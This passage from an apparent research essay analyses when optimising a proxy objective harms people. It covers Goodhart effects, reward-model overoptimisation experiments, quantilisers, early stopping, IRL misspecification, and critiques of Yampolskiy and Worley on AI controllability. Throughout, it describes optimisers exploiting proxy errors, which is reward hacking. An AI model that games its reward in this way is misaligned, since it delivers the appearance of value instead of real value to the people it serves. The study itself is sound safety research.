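Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement, each of those rises to about 7.1. If the other two attributes have a floor of zero, the total is then about 14.1, which is about 30% less than the best state. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation,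 the true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. They found that maximising any two of the four attributes eventually left people worse off than at the start.

Optimising an incomplete proxy can also make people arbitrarily badly off if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Their main theorem is that this is guaranteed for every incomplete proxy exactly when a condition called Compactness holds. Compactness requires that, for any level of value, the states that reach that level and satisfy the cost constraint, ignoring the floors, form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the total value stays above that level.

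Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, questions whether this condition explains why proxies fail. In his example, the true value is $x + y$, where $x$ might be happiness and $y$ beauty. Neither can be negative, and feasible states satisfy

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy includes only happiness, $x$. The machine reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness until $2^x = 19$, for a total of about 4.25.

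| Starting state | Value at the start | Value after maximising $x$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 3)$ | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
| $(2, 2)$ | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

Compactness holds in both rows, but people lose only in the first, because in the second the floor on beauty limits how much of it the machine can give up. If beauty could fall to −10, the machine would give up ten more units of it for about 0.07 more happiness, and the total would be −5.7. Compactness therefore shows only that people would lose if the floors were low enough.

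Neth also thinks that Compactness excludes too much, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. For instance, an S-shaped function could squeeze every value of $x + y$ into the range between 0 and 1. The states would keep their order and the machine would still sacrifice beauty for happiness, but Compactness would no longer hold.

He proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, is that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Since the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, it can't lead to such a state. In the example, the machine falls short by $6.64 - 4.25$, or about 2.4, wherever it starts.

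Actual Balance instead compares the result with the starting state. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the starting state. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds when the starting state is $(3, 3)$ but not when it is $(2, 2)$.

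Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for many real cases. He imagines a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. The department might benefit from publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if it floods journals with versions of the same paper, no number of them will make up for the lost significance. He notes that these results all concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm begins.

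Fragility requires a *large* loss, which neither of Neth's conditions implies. In the example, the proxy omits half of what matters, but the machine still achieves 64% of the attainable value. If the true value were the product of $x$ and $y$ instead of their sum, the best state would be worth about 11 and the machine would achieve zero.

Omitting an attribute can even be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the true value is $x + 2y$, feasible states satisfy $x + y \le 5$, and the proxy is $y$. If neither attribute can be negative, the machine chooses $x = 0$ and $y = 5$, which also maximizes the true value. A unit of resources always does more good when spent on $y$ than on $x$, so people lose nothing when the machine ignores $x$.

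### The wrong weights

A designer can also list everything that matters but misjudge how much each thing matters. Cross and colleagues give the example of a true value of $2a + b$ and a proxy of $a + 2b$. The amount of true value lost by optimizing the proxy depends on which combinations of $a$ and $b$ are feasible. In each case below, neither $a$ nor $b$ can be negative.

| Feasible combinations | Best true value | True value of the proxy's choice | Share lost |
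|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b \le 10$ | 20, at $(10, 0)$ | 10, at $(0, 10)$ | 50% |
| $a^2 + b^2 \le 100$ | 22.4, at $(8.9, 4.5)$ | 17.9, at $(4.5, 8.9)$ | 20% |
| $a \le 5$ and $b \le 5$ | 15, at $(5, 5)$ | 15, at $(5, 5)$ | 0% |

In the first case, gaining one unit of $a$ always means giving up one unit of $b$, so the machine puts everything into whichever attribute the proxy weights more heavily. In the second, the higher an attribute already is, the more of the other must be given up to raise it further, so even a machine with the wrong weights produces a mixture. In the third, raising one attribute doesn't lower the other, so the weights don't matter. The error is the same in all three cases, so the feasible set affects the loss as much as the error does.

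Swapping the two weights is a large error. A smaller error, such as using the proxy $2a + 1.1b$, would cause no loss under $a + b \le 10$ and a loss of less than 0.1% under $a^2 + b^2 \le 100$. As the error grows, the loss under $a^2 + b^2 \le 100$ increases gradually, but under $a + b \le 10$ there is no loss until the proxy gives $b$ more weight than $a$, and then half the value is lost at once.

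The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible states where increasing one attribute means reducing another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible set is bounded, some proxy that rewards every attribute can push true value down to a level $\eta$ exactly when the frontier contains a state worth $\eta$ or less. In the second row of the table, the worst state on the frontier is $(0, 10)$, which is worth 10. Optimizing some proxy that rewards both $a$ and $b$ would therefore lose 55% of the attainable value.

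In one example, a machine buys ingredients for a restaurant and prepares the meals. Its designers have trained it with a proxy that rewards both the number of meals and the satisfaction of the customers. For some proxies of this kind, the best state is at one end of the frontier between the two, where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody, even though the designers might hope for a compromise.

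A complete list of attributes still gives some protection, because the machine always heads for the frontier and so does not waste resources. It can reach the worst feasible state only if that state is on the frontier and no other feasible state is worse on every attribute. Feasible sets with such a state exist, but Cross and colleagues consider them unnatural. They say the same of feasible sets where wrong weights can do no harm, such as the one in the third row.

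### Experiments with learned reward models

Developers of language models make errors like these when they train a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to score a model's responses. The reward model is a proxy for what people prefer. The loss from optimising it is difficult to measure because nobody has the true score for every response.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton avoided this problem by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against these proxies. The gold score first rose, roughly in proportion to the square root of how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour, and then fell. A year later, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues explained a similar pattern in simpler decision problems. As optimisation continues, the policy reaches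 the boundary of the feasible set, where changes that raise the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) studied how the result depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of responses to a varied set of prompts. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and picked the response that the proxy scored highest, first from only a few responses and then from increasing numbers, up to all 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that the picked responses reached at any of these numbers.

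The peak improvement grew slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. That quantity increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The pattern was similar when a third of the comparisons had the wrong label. The exact formula is still uncertain, since $\log M$ without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well.

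Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit on the possible improvement from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is the spread of those rewards, $K$ measures how far the language model moves from its original behaviour, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

$$\text{improvement} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

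Suppose one response in a hundred is relevant. With 600 comparisons, the improvement can't exceed about 2.3 standard deviations, however hard the developers optimise. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 4.2, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit.

This limit doesn't explain why the gold score eventually falls. To show that developers can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each response at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Optimising that proxy harder eventually stops raising the expected true reward, but never lowers it. So a shortage of data can't be the only reason the gold score falls. The reward model probably scores some responses much higher than the comparisons justify.

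Larger reward models also seem to help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examined language models used as reward models, or judges, in 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and training method. The best gold ratings tended to rise with the size of both the policy and the judge. But the analysis fitted six coefficients to those 16 results, did not repeat the training with different random seeds, and used the same learned evaluator both to give the gold ratings and to choose which versions to count.

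These experiments use realistic errors, which the existence theorems do not, and optimising the proxies brings real gains before any harm appears. This is some evidence against the strongest versions of the fragility claim. However, picking the best of 8,192 responses is far weaker optimisation than Yudkowsky had in mind. The gold standard is also a learned model, so the experiments measure how far two networks diverge. Aouad and colleagues say their results still need testing with human preferences.

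### Limiting how hard the machine optimises

If moderate optimisation helps and extreme optimisation harms, a designer might do best to limit the agent's capabilities. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In their model, some proxy will improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, however little information people can convey about the true reward.

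One way to limit optimisation is to use a quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. Cross and colleagues describe a quantiliser as selecting an action from the top fraction $q$ of actions instead of taking the best one. The woman's machine in the first section did this when it picked at random from the three highest-scoring menus.

A quantiliser takes a starting distribution over actions and keeps only the top fraction $q$, which makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. In the earlier example of the junction with twenty switches, if the proxy is wrong only about the crash, a maximiser causes the crash every time, while a quantiliser that chooses evenly from the top 1% of settings causes it about once in 10,500 choices.

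Even so, if the quantiliser makes 10,000 such choices a year, the chance of at least one crash is about 60%. Quantilising also protects people only from errors about actions that are rare before any optimisation. If the machine would already choose an overrated action 30% of the time, and that action has the highest proxy score, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ will choose it every time.

Some methods are designed to keep a language model's responses within the range that its reward model can score reliably. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested one such method on two small models, using a threshold to control how cautious the training was. With higher thresholds, the reward model stayed more accurate on the language model's responses. But when the threshold was too high, the responses had a lower win rate, which estimates how often people would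 prefer them.

Another approach is early stopping. In Neth's version, which he calls "chill optimization", we build the best proxy we can, optimise it until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. Suppose that, in his example of happiness and beauty, the machine starts at $(2, 2)$ and uses up spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty. Happiness rises to 4 and the total to 6. The machine then starts trading beauty for happiness, and the total falls to 4.25. Someone who compared only the start and the end would see a small gain, from 4 to 4.25, and miss that stopping at 6 would have achieved far more.

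Early stopping requires people to notice when true value starts to fall and to still be able to switch the machine off. Neth accepts that noticing the decline is often difficult, because the effects may be delayed, or something other than the machine may have caused it. True value might also fall from the start, if the machine sacrifices beauty immediately.

Developers could use the formula from Aouad and colleagues to help choose a stopping point in advance. They recommend letting $K$ grow roughly with $\log(pM)$, because optimising further cannot raise the limit on improvement and may exploit the proxy's errors. If developers have 600 comparisons and one response in a hundred is relevant, the limit stops rising once they pick from more than about 35 responses. But $p$ is a simplified measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, so developers would have to estimate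 the right stopping point by experiment.

Developers can also update the proxy as they go. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy can work much better in their model. At each stage, the designer finds the attributes where a given amount of resources makes the most and the least difference to true value. The robot then trades only between these and leaves everything else unchanged. If Compactness holds, the robot eventually reaches the best feasible state.

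Neth objects that the designer would need to measure how every attribute affects true value in every state, but designers usually rely on a proxy because they can't measure this. The robot would also have to hold the remaining attributes constant, including those nobody knows how to measure.

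## Why neither claim implies the other

The results on ambiguous preferences mostly compare interpretations of a person, without showing that a slightly wrong interpretation would do much harm. The results on faulty proxies take the standard $V$ as given. Four small examples show that either claim can hold with or without the other.

### Four cases

Suppose two admissible readings of a woman's behaviour score four options as follows.

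| Option | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 7 |

Her preferences are unstable under interpretation, because B is second on one reading and last on the other. But they are not fragile, because A leads by 3 points on both readings. A machine that optimises either reading chooses A, so she loses nothing whichever is right. A proxy that is within 1 point of the standard on every option also still puts A first.

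Her good result depends on A being available. If A sells out, a machine using the first reading chooses B, which is the worst remaining option under the second. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a large family of changes to a reward function that keep the same policies optimal but can reorder the rest. Their analysis holds the environment fixed. If the environment changes, the optimal policies for the original and altered reward functions may differ.

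Now suppose a lock has 10,000 possible codes. Opening it is worth 10 to its owner, and only 4182 opens it. If a clerk copies the code as 4183, the machine enters 4183 and the door stays shut. One wrong digit loses all the value, although everyone agrees on what the owner wants. The error is small if we count digits or codes, since the proxy scores 9,998 codes correctly. But it scores the other two wrong by the full 10 points, so the $2e$ bound gives no protection: it allows a loss of 20, and only 10 is at stake.

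Both claims hold if the owner wrote the code by hand and the second digit could be read as a 1 or a 7. Two careful readers might settle on 4182 and 4782, and each code is worthless if the other reading is correct.

Neither claim holds for a hotel guest who wants her room anywhere between 19 and 23 degrees and says so. Nobody disputes what she wants, and a thermostat set to 21 can be off by two degrees in either direction and still keep the room within her range.

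The first two cases prove that neither claim implies the other. The last two show that the claims can also be both true or both false.

### A large loss from a large error

Unstable readings can easily look like evidence of fragility, because acting on the wrong reading may be disastrous. Suppose two readings score three options as follows:

| Option | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
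| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

If the second reading is right and the machine optimises the first, it chooses A and the woman loses everything. But the readings differ by 10 points on both A and B, on a scale that has only 10 points. The first reading is nothing like a slightly wrong version of the second. The example therefore shows that a very large error can be very costly, which is no evidence of fragility. (C is tolerable on both readings, which matters to a machine that can't tell which is right.)

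We can make this exact with the distance between reward functions that Skalse and colleagues designed to track loss. It is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Treating each example as a single choice gives the following distances.

| Pair | Distance | Share of attainable value lost |
|---|---|---|
| The two readings of four options | 0.65 | None |
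| The two readings of three options | 0.99 | All |
| Codes 4182 and 4183 | 0.71 | All |
| Any reward function and its negative | 1.00 | All |

Every pair that causes a total loss is far apart by this measure. The first pair causes no loss but is also far apart, because the distance depends on choices such as B against D as well as the choice of the best option.

The sign-flipped reward from the planner proof belongs with the three options. Its description is close to the original's, but its value is as far away as possible. Someone worried about programming mistakes could reasonably call a stray minus sign a small error. By that standard the lock code is fragile too, since one wrong digit is enough. However, testing would catch the minus sign more easily. A designer who tried a few ordinary choices would probably notice that every preference was reversed, but he could check thousands of codes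 without trying either of the two affected by the clerk's error.

### What would connect the two claims

An argument from instability to fragility needs five more premises.

1. One of the readings is the right standard.
2. The readings disagree about which outcomes are best.
3. A machine optimises the other reading hard.
4. The outcome it chooses is nearly worthless by the right standard.
5. The two readings are close, by whatever distance the claim of fragility uses.

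Each premise can fail while the readings still differ.

| Premise | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. A right standard | A worker picks an apple in the morning and a Mars bar in the late afternoon, and no fact settles which is better for her |
| 2. Different best outcomes | The four options, where both readings choose A |
| 3. Hard optimisation | The handwritten code stays in a drawer and nobody enters either version |
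| 4. A nearly worthless result | One reader thinks the hotel guest likes 20 degrees best and another thinks 22, but she is comfortable at both |
| 5. Close readings | The three options, where the readings are almost opposites |

The fourth premise entails the second, but an argument can fail at the second before anyone has measured a loss.

The fifth premise is the hardest to establish. Evidence of instability is evidence that two readings are far apart, so if we use the same distance for both claims, the pairs of readings that best demonstrate instability can't demonstrate fragility. The handwritten code avoids this problem only because we measure the error by counting digits and the disagreement by the ranking of codes. Even when all five premises are true, they establish only the weakest version of fragility, that some nearby proxy is ruinous.

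Fragility is not evidence of instability either. It concerns what would happen if a proxy were slightly wrong, not whether sensible people disagree about the standard. Learning that one wrong digit keeps the door shut doesn't make the owner's handwriting harder to read. Complex values may be both harder to interpret and easier to specify wrongly, but then complexity is the evidence for both claims. Someone who starts from fragility has to argue for complexity separately, since the lock code is fragile and very simple. Fragility does change how much a disagreement matters. Two readers can ignore a one-degree disagreement about the temperature of the guest's room, but not a one-digit disagreement about the code.

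There is a combined claim that is easier to defend: a small change in interpretation can produce a large loss. Let $\rho(I,J)$ measure how much two interpretations differ, for example in how impatient they take a person to be. The claim is that, for some small $\delta$, there are admissible interpretations $I$ and $J$ with $\rho(I,J) \le \delta$ and

$$L(V_J; V_I) \ge \lambda\,\big(\max V_I - \min V_I\big),$$

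where $V_I$ is the right standard, the maximum and minimum are over feasible outcomes, and $\lambda$ is close to 1.

The combined claim has two steps. A small change in interpretation alters the value function, and optimising the altered function causes a loss. Either step can magnify the change. With the handwritten code, the first step does, because a short pen stroke separates two very different rankings of the codes. The combined claim therefore requires the interpretations to be close, but not the two value functions. It still requires a correct standard and a machine that optimises.

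### When a slightly wrong model of a person is harmless

Researchers have studied the first link by asking how accurate a machine's model of human behaviour must be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compare the error in the model with the error in the reward that a machine infers using it. They measure the model's error by how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones (the KL divergence), and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

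The paper's first theorem shows that, for any problem with continuous actions and any set of observations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the model but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether she prefers low numbers or high ones. She behaves as the model predicts, except that if she strongly prefers low numbers, she also gives one tiny interval a billion times its normal weight. When the interval is narrow enough, she still almost never picks from it, so the model is almost perfect. But if the interval is near 1 and the only pick the machine sees falls in it, the machine will infer that she likes high numbers, although the better explanation is that she likes low ones and has this quirk.

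Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the observations fall. They prove a more hopeful result under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option better must not make the person turn against it, so someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one and $c$ a measure of how strongly the assumption holds, then

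$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error of the model}.$$

Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the distance itself by about 29%.

The assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, and even where the assumption holds, the guarantee can be weak. Hong and colleagues show that when a person has mistaken beliefs about what her actions will do, the model's error is at most the error in those beliefs multiplied by $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 80,000. An error of 0.01 in the beliefs then gives a limit of 800, which is too high to be informative.

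Their experiments went much better than this limit suggests. Some used simulated people who underestimated chance or cared too little about later rewards. Another used 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, in which the machine had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then built models of the players by mixing this program with near-perfect play in different proportions. The more of the imitation a model contained, the more accurately the machine located the pad, and no small error in the model produced a terrible inference.

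These are easy conditions, though. The unknown reward was a single number, and the models improved by moving straight towards the right answer. The designer who models the cake buyer doesn't know whether to move towards a model in which she buys what she wants or one in which she lapses.

### When a tiny error removes the guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data and measure error by a distance that doesn't track loss. They instead use the distance from the table above and let the true reward be any function. Under these conditions, a machine that is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

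Suppose a woman can stop at a café on her way home, and she discounts each later step by a factor of 0.90. A machine observes how readily she stops and searches for a reward function that would explain her behavior, but it assumes her discount factor is 0.91.

| Possible reward function | Entering the café | Leaving it | Total at 0.91 | Total at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small pleasure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
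| An ordeal, then relief | −909 | 1,000 | 1 | −9 |

At the assumed discount rate, both functions make stopping worth 1, so her behaviour fits them equally well. At her real discount rate, the second function implies that she should walk past. If the machine adopts that function and later learns her real rate, it will steer her away from a café she enjoys.

With an error of 0.01 in the discount factor, the relief must be worth more than 100 times the pleasure to reverse the choice, and with an error of 0.001, more than 1,000 times. A designer who could rule out such functions might recover a guarantee. For example, Skalse and Abate note in their 2022 paper that the problem disappears if only one step in the environment carries any reward. But the designer would need to be sure of not ruling out the true function as well, and some real ordeals, perhaps including marathon training, may end in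 a nearly equal reward.

A mistake about how the world responds to her actions has a similar effect. In a version of an example from Skalse and Abate, someone who steps right on an icy floor moves directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for moving directly right and gives 2 for either diagonal. Both give the opposite scores for the matching moves to the left. A step to the right earns an average of 1 point under either function, so her behaviour on ice can't show which one she has. On a dry floor, where she always moves in the direction she steps, she would go right under the first function and left under the second.

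Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the record of someone's behaviour can reverse her inferred preferences, under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward. For example, someone who barely prefers cake acts almost exactly like someone who barely prefers fruit, so a small error can lead a machine to send fruit to the person who prefers cake. She loses very little when this happens. The distance still treats the two preferences as complete opposites, because it measures her loss relative to the difference between her best and worst outcomes, which is also tiny.

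The disagreement with Hong and colleagues is mostly about which reward functions to consider and whether to plan for the worst of them. If the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, the possibilities don't include ordeals followed by relief.

### What follows for the cake buyer

Some wrong models of how a person chooses do no harm. Many machines use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Skalse and Abate prove in the 2022 paper that such a machine still finds the right optimal policies if the person actually follows any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest. If the model is wrong only about how random the person's choices are, the machine recovers the whole ranking of policies. A machine that models the person as always acting optimally has no such tolerance for error.

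If fruit is best for the cake buyer, the guarantee for Boltzmann rationality doesn't cover her, because her most frequent choice isn't her best one.

In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person looked no more than four steps ahead and walked to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she couldn't see the one at the top. A machine that assumed she had seen both would infer that the bottom reward was not much worse than the top one.

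None of this shows how much a machine would lose by optimising the reward it infers. Hong and colleagues don't try to put a limit on that loss, because some environments amplify small disagreements between reward functions, and the designer may not know where the machine will work. Fragility could enter the combined claim here, at its second link. Skalse and Abate's distance does track loss. When it is large, at least one change of policy that counts as an improvement under the inferred reward would be much worse under the true one. But the policy that scores best under the inferred reward may still be a good one, as with the four options. Their theorems therefore support the combined claim only as a statement about the worst case.

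The risk is greater when the machine works in a new environment. In their longer analysis, Skalse and Abate find that Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves little ambiguity about the reward in the environment where the machine observed it. In a new environment, the remaining ambiguity can be too great to guarantee good behaviour, even if the model of the person is correct. New environments are also a main reason for inferring rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) explains that a machine that only had to repeat the demonstrations where it saw them could copy the behaviour directly.

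More recent guarantees rely on stronger assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a person acts on a reward function close to the true one. If the machine is wrong only about how random her choices are, her shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times the square of the relative mismatch. Doubling the mismatch from 10% to 20% therefore raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.04 times the constant. This limits how misleading her demonstrations are, but does not yet limit the machine's own loss.

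*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a machine that learns from people's comparisons but has a slightly wrong model of the situation. With suitable tuning, the resulting bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the model's error, so cutting the error to a quarter roughly halves the bias. Skalse and Abate found no such guarantee for errors about the environment, but the 2026 result gives less weight to errors in aspects of the reward that the comparisons rarely test.

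A machine can also misjudge someone because its records are incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's decision may look like a mistake only because nobody recorded something she saw. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make her actions look optimal. If a designer applied it to the woman's shopping, he might find that buying cake would have been optimal if the fruit was mouldy on those evenings, which he could then check. But if the fruit was fine, the method would still search for another missing observation to explain the cake, because it assumes that she buys what is best for her.

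## Where published arguments pass from one claim to the other

An author who warns about badly specified goals can draw three conclusions from interpretive instability. Suppose the designer can't tell whether the woman wants cake or wants to give it up. The author might conclude that the designer will probably give the machine a wrong goal, or that the goal could be badly wrong, because one reading puts cake near the top and the other near the bottom. Both conclusions are reasonable. But an author who concludes that even a slightly wrong goal would ruin her dinners has mistaken one claim for the other, because disagreement about what she wants is no evidence of how much harm small errors do.

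It can be hard to tell which of these an author means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on value alignment, observes that researchers often don't specify what they mean by human values. On a charitable reading, though, the authors below mostly use instability to show that errors are likely or large, and they argue separately about how much harm errors do.

### Hard to specify, and separately fragile

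Cross and colleagues place the two claims close together when they call fragility "an especially concerning idea since human values are difficult to specify", citing Armstrong and Mindermann for the difficulty. They offer this difficulty as a reason to worry about fragility, not as a reason to believe in it. If small errors in specifying human values lead to bad outcomes, it matters more that those values are hard to specify.

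They also cite work on contracts, which are hard to write because nobody can foresee every circumstance. That difficulty does not depend on interpretation. A couple may know exactly what kitchen they want and still fail to tell the builder what to do if he finds a well under the floor.

The theorems don't depend on either citation, and would still hold if somebody refuted Armstrong and Mindermann. It is legitimate to use one result to argue that errors are likely and another to describe the harm some errors could cause.

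But the two results fit together less well than the citation suggests. In the model, training guarantees that the machine's scores match the human scores on most outcomes. Checking this requires knowing the human scores for at least a sample of outcomes. If the researchers have misunderstood the woman, they will compare the machine with the wrong standard, and a machine that matches it perfectly could still send the wrong food. The theorems don't cover that error, because they take the standard as given.

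Cross and colleagues also list Everitt and colleagues' proof about corrupted rewards among earlier attempts to model fragility. That proof sets no limit on the size of the corruption, so it fits better with the difficulty of finding the right goal. This misclassification doesn't affect Cross and colleagues' results.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* also argues in two steps. First, developers can't in practice capture everything they intend in a formal objective, so some misspecification is inevitable. Second, unless someone describes the resulting gaps mathematically, nobody can distinguish them from gaps that cause Goodhart failures under strong optimisation. Being unable to tell them apart is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that such a failure is likely.

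Neth separates the two questions more clearly. He holds that proxies cause problems even if there is a correct way to trade off the things people value, so his argument should also matter to a reader who thinks preferences are completely settled.

### Yampolskiy's list of obstacles

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Much of the paper lists obstacles, often as quotations. Yampolskiy applies to them the rule that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving an unsolvable sub-problem. Value alignment, brittleness and unidentifiability appear under separate headings.

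Under "unidentifiability", Yampolskiy quotes Armstrong and Mindermann to show that designers can't derive a safe reward function from behaviour alone. The quotation includes the phrase "high regret", but Armstrong and Mindermann's half-maximal regret bound comes from comparing opposite reward functions, so it concerns a large loss from a large error. Yampolskiy does not use the quotation to show that small errors cause large losses.

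"Brittleness" has a third meaning in this paper. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant on programs that reason from statements written by a programmer. Each statement may seem reasonable, but combining them in ways the programmer didn't plan for can produce unreasonable results. This meaning is closer to fragility than to instability, though it doesn't depend on optimisation.

Yampolskiy comes closest to mixing the two claims under the heading on value alignment. He quotes Vinding, who writes that even one person's present preferences could not determine with much precision what future world she would prefer, and cites Turchin's view that human values don't exist as stable, coherent objects. He also quotes a warning that some gap between people's values and a machine's will always remain, and that "a sufficiently powerful AI could 'exploit' this gap". Yampolskiy doesn't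 say that a small gap is dangerous because preferences are inconsistent, though a reader could easily draw that inference.

His own view of the cost comes from an all-or-nothing standard of safety. He writes that where the impact could be existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety", and that any difference between our values and a superintelligence's leaves us unsafe. A formal definition that he quotes from the alignment researcher Gordon Worley is similarly strict. It calls a machine $A$ aligned with a person $H$ if, for all options $x$ and $y$,

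$$U_H(x) \le U_H(y) \ \text{ implies } \ U_A(x) \le U_A(y).$$

A machine fails this test whether it swaps the woman's ninth and tenth favourite dinners or reverses her whole list. An author who uses a definition like this can go from "some error is certain" to "failure is certain" without measuring any loss.

The argument from unidentifiability is also too weak to support Yampolskiy's rule. Unidentifiability would make control impossible only if control required inferring preferences from behaviour alone. The passage he quotes continues with the claim that simple normative assumptions would address the problem. And people can control some machines safely without knowing anyone's complete value function, as the hotel guest does with her thermostat.

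### A large gap between measure and target

In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley (2020) proposes research into what human values are. He argues that building an aligned machine probably requires a mathematically precise account of the structure of human values, though not necessarily of their content. He lists several problems with using preferences for this purpose, including that "Goodhart effects are robust" and that nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without normative assumptions. He lists these two problems separately, and added the Goodhart one later because he had forgotten it.

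Both claims come up together in the comments. Rohin Shah agreed that people are confused about human values but doubted that we need to understand those values to build aligned machines. He wrote that his friends are also confused about values but are more or less aligned with him, and that a superintelligent machine like them "sounds broadly fine".

Worley replied that Shah's friends seem aligned only because they have little power to optimise, and that judging alignment from behaviour leaves so much room for error that a machine would almost certainly deviate from what people want. Shah answered that he relies on much more than behaviour. He judges his friends partly from a general understanding of how people work. With a machine, he would want to know what its training rewards, and he would question early versions while they were still simple enough to understand. Worley held that a wide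 gap would still remain between the measure and the target, and that the machine would stray far enough to "readily lead to Goodharting". Shah objected that "you are asserting that Goodhart problems are robust, rather than arguing for it".

Worley uses the need for normative assumptions to argue that the error is large, and he relies on optimisation to explain why it would do harm, so he isn't mistaking one claim for the other. But Shah is right that Worley gives little argument in this exchange for the step from a large error to a disaster.

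Worley's examples don't supply that argument. Asked whether the world would be better or worse if a friend became ten times as intelligent, he expected it to be worse, because people are usually too ineffective for their mistakes to do much harm. He compared such a friend to well-meaning rulers whose power amplified their errors, citing Stalin's collectivisation of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan and Hugo Chávez's nationalisations. Shah had said in advance that he would probably doubt either that such rulers meant well or that they had the power to impose their decisions. Worley conceded that greater intelligence also helps someone foresee consequences, which dictators often fail to do.

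Shah's comparison also has a gap, because his friends' values may be close to his in ordinary life and still differ in ways that matter after much stronger optimisation. Carlsmith worried about this when he considered friends who would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss. Shah thinks a well-intentioned superintelligent machine could make mistakes but would be unlikely to make existentially catastrophic ones, and he gives no more argument for this than Worley gives for his view.

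### Disappointment is not disaster

Worley made a longer case in an earlier essay, *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*. The term "Goodhart's curse" combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse. According to Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a powerful agent optimising a proxy will implicitly seek out the places where the proxy is higher than the true value.

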